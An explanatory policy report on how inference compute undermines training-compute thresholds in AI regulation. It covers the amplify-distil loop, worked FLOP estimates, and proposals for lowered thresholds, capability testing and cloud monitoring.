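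Ord added in October that inference could increase some risks of misuse, because more models could reach the necessary performance on a small number of tasks. The protection provided by higher costs is also temporary. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a hundredfold increase in cost disappears in two to three years.

Inference can run in many smaller data centres, while large training runs benefit from having their chips in one place. Ord expects this to make chip export controls, customer checks and the monitoring of large data centres less effective.

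### Using inference to make training data

A developer can also use inference to produce training data for a better model. If the new model learns to give the same answers with fewer tokens, its users no longer have to pay for all that inference. Ord describes a loop that could repeat this many times:

1. **Amplify.** The model uses search, long reasoning or many attempts to produce better answers than it could give directly.
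2. **Distil.** The developer trains a new model to produce those answers with much less inference.
3. **Repeat.** The developer amplifies the new model in the same way.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go through this loop, starting from a random network. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, using search to choose their moves. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which produced better training data.

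Ord calculates that the program's 29 million games amounted to about 1,160 rounds. After 36 hours, it surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it could beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. By the end of training, the network had learned much of what originally required search, and it played at roughly the level of a human professional without it.

A developer could have a language model generate proofs or programs, keep those that pass a check, and train a new model to reach the same results with little or no written reasoning. Essays have no such check, so the developer could have a model write and edit many versions, then select the best.

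#### Does the loop work for language models?

A single round can work well when the teacher is a stronger model, as with the small models trained on R1's reasoning. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite an experiment in which a game-playing agent learned from expert agents. It matched an agent trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps, and eventually scored 42% higher. However, this saving excludes the compute used to train the experts.

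The full loop is harder because each new model has to improve on the one that produced its data. Reinforcement learning already has some features of this loop. If Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning mostly helps models produce answers they could already find with many attempts, distillation might reduce the compute needed to use a model without greatly extending what it can solve.

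Errors in checking could also accumulate, because the next model would learn from any wrong answers that passed.

Ord wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the full loop successfully with language models. Ruiloba Portilla found circumstantial evidence that the loop has become more practical. Running models has become much cheaper. Models have also shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the ideal size for their training compute, which makes large amounts of synthetic data cheaper to produce. But small models are also cheaper to offer to customers, so this trend doesn't show that developers are using the loop.

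#### How the gain becomes lasting

Suppose the 91-billion-parameter model from the first section needs a million tokens to solve a task, and its developer wants a version that needs only 10,000. The developer generates 100,000 solutions and trains the model on short versions of them.

| Step | Tokens | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the solutions | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Train on the short versions | 1 billion | 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP |
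| Saving each time the new model does the task | 990,000 | 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP |

If distillation succeeds, the model must complete about 104,000 tasks to save as much compute as distillation required. The whole process takes less than 2% of the 10^24 FLOP used to train the original model. Every later user gets the saving, including anyone who steals or downloads the weights, so distillation would remove the protection that heavy inference had provided.

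The loop could also hide progress from regulators. Ord argues that the EU threshold leads to oversight only when a developer places a model on the EU market, so a company could make large improvements internally without outsiders knowing. However, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a legal analysis in which Pistillo finds that the AI Act does cover systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. It remains unclear how regulators would apply the Act's duties to inference.

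### Lowering thresholds to allow for inference

A regulator could lower a threshold by the amount of training compute that inference might replace. The table starts from the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The last column uses Pistillo and Villalobos's counts from the end of 2024, so the current counts are probably higher.

| Training compute that inference can replace | Lowered threshold | Developers or models above it |
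|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 10^24 FLOP | Fewer than 40 organisations |
| 2 OOM | 10^23 FLOP | Hundreds of models |
| 3 OOM | 10^22 FLOP | Even more models |

Setting the margin by the tasks that are easiest to check would therefore subject many models that pose little danger to the rules. It would also conflict with the pressure Bertuzzi describes to raise the threshold, which comes from concern that tens of models will soon pass 10^25 FLOP.

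Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting unusually heavy inference toward a model's training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead of the usual 10^11 or so. They treat this as equivalent to two orders of magnitude of additional training, which brings the model to 10^26 FLOP and over the EU threshold. They describe the increase in inference as three orders of magnitude, but it is four.

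The baseline of 10^11 FLOP per request also needs raising, because that figure is closer to the compute a model of this kind uses for one token. The 91-billion-parameter model can generate only about 5,500 tokens with 10^15 FLOP, so an ordinary reasoning answer could exceed the threshold.

In the Forethought version, Ord raises a more basic problem with counting inference during use. The same model would be above the threshold for one user and below it for another, so regulators would have to control how people use a model as well as how developers train it. He suggests applying the normal threshold to most models and a lower one, such as 10^24 FLOP, to models trained to benefit from heavy inference. This would still be more complicated than a single limit, and the lower threshold might cover most new models now that reasoning training is common.

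The need for a margin depends on what the threshold does. If the EU's threshold misses a model, the Commission can still designate the model based on its capabilities. MIRI's 10^24 limit is itself a ban on larger training runs, so a mistake about how much inference can add would be more serious. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training-compute thresholds remain useful, because models with more training still score higher at any given token budget. But he thinks regulators should allow for gains from inference and keep measuring them.

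### Counting the compute behind synthetic data

A rule can count the inference used to make training data without having to track how customers use a finished model. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, synthetic data generation already counts towards cumulative training compute.

In the worked example, one round takes about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP if the compute used to generate solutions counts, but only 5.5 × 10^20 if it doesn't. Under a total limit of 10^23 FLOP, a developer could complete about five rounds in the first case and 180 in the second.

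This approach works less well when one company trains a model on another's outputs. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model below the threshold. They suggest applying the rules to the smaller model whenever its teacher is above the threshold. Alternatively, regulators could set a threshold ten times lower for models trained this way (10^24 FLOP in the EU). Either rule requires reliable records of where training data came from.

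### Testing models with large token budgets

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow per call, and test for dangerous capabilities both at that budget and at smaller ones. Developers would also keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses for auditors to examine. A known weakness of these records is that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

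A limit per call can also miss much of what an agent does, since one task may involve hundreds of calls. Caparelli Piochi adds that the combined inference compute can far exceed training compute. That is plausible for all of a model's users together, but not for a typical single task. With the 91-billion-parameter model, 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/110,000 of its training compute.

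Testing at the largest available budget makes sense when the developer controls access. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a recommended budget but can't stop anyone from exceeding it. Goemans and colleagues suggest choosing budgets by asking what someone with particular resources could achieve in a given time. For example, a tester might consider a person with one server and a month to use it.

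A test before release can't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend retesting models as new techniques appear and forecasting performance at inference budgets too expensive to test. Forecasts are more promising for inference than for other kinds of improvement because performance often follows a measurable curve, though plateaus make long extrapolations risky. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account.

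### Regulating capabilities, developers and cloud providers

Rules based on capability can apply to a dangerous model however it became dangerous. The EU can already designate models this way, but Ord writes that California could not do the same under SB 53. But a model's capabilities are known only after testing, and testing every small model with a large budget would be expensive. A compute threshold can help decide which models to test first. Ansari similarly calls thresholds a useful pre-screen but not sufficient regulation on their own.

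Regulators could also regulate the developer as a whole, requiring it to assess and report its internal progress, including models it hasn't released. This would help with the training loop, since outsiders might not see a new model until many rounds were complete. Goemans and colleagues warn that such rules could favour established companies or become a paperwork exercise. They also work poorly when many separate groups develop or modify open-weight models.

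Cloud providers could check customers' identities and look for unusual amounts of inference. But heavy inference may be too common to stand out, and inspecting what customers run raises privacy problems. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and found that commercial providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

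Cloud controls also don't apply to someone who runs an open-weight model on their own server. The last chance to control such a model is before its developer releases the weights. After that, protection has to come from making the harm itself more difficult. Goemans and colleagues give the example of DNA manufacturers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and can stop an order regardless of which model helped the customer plan it.
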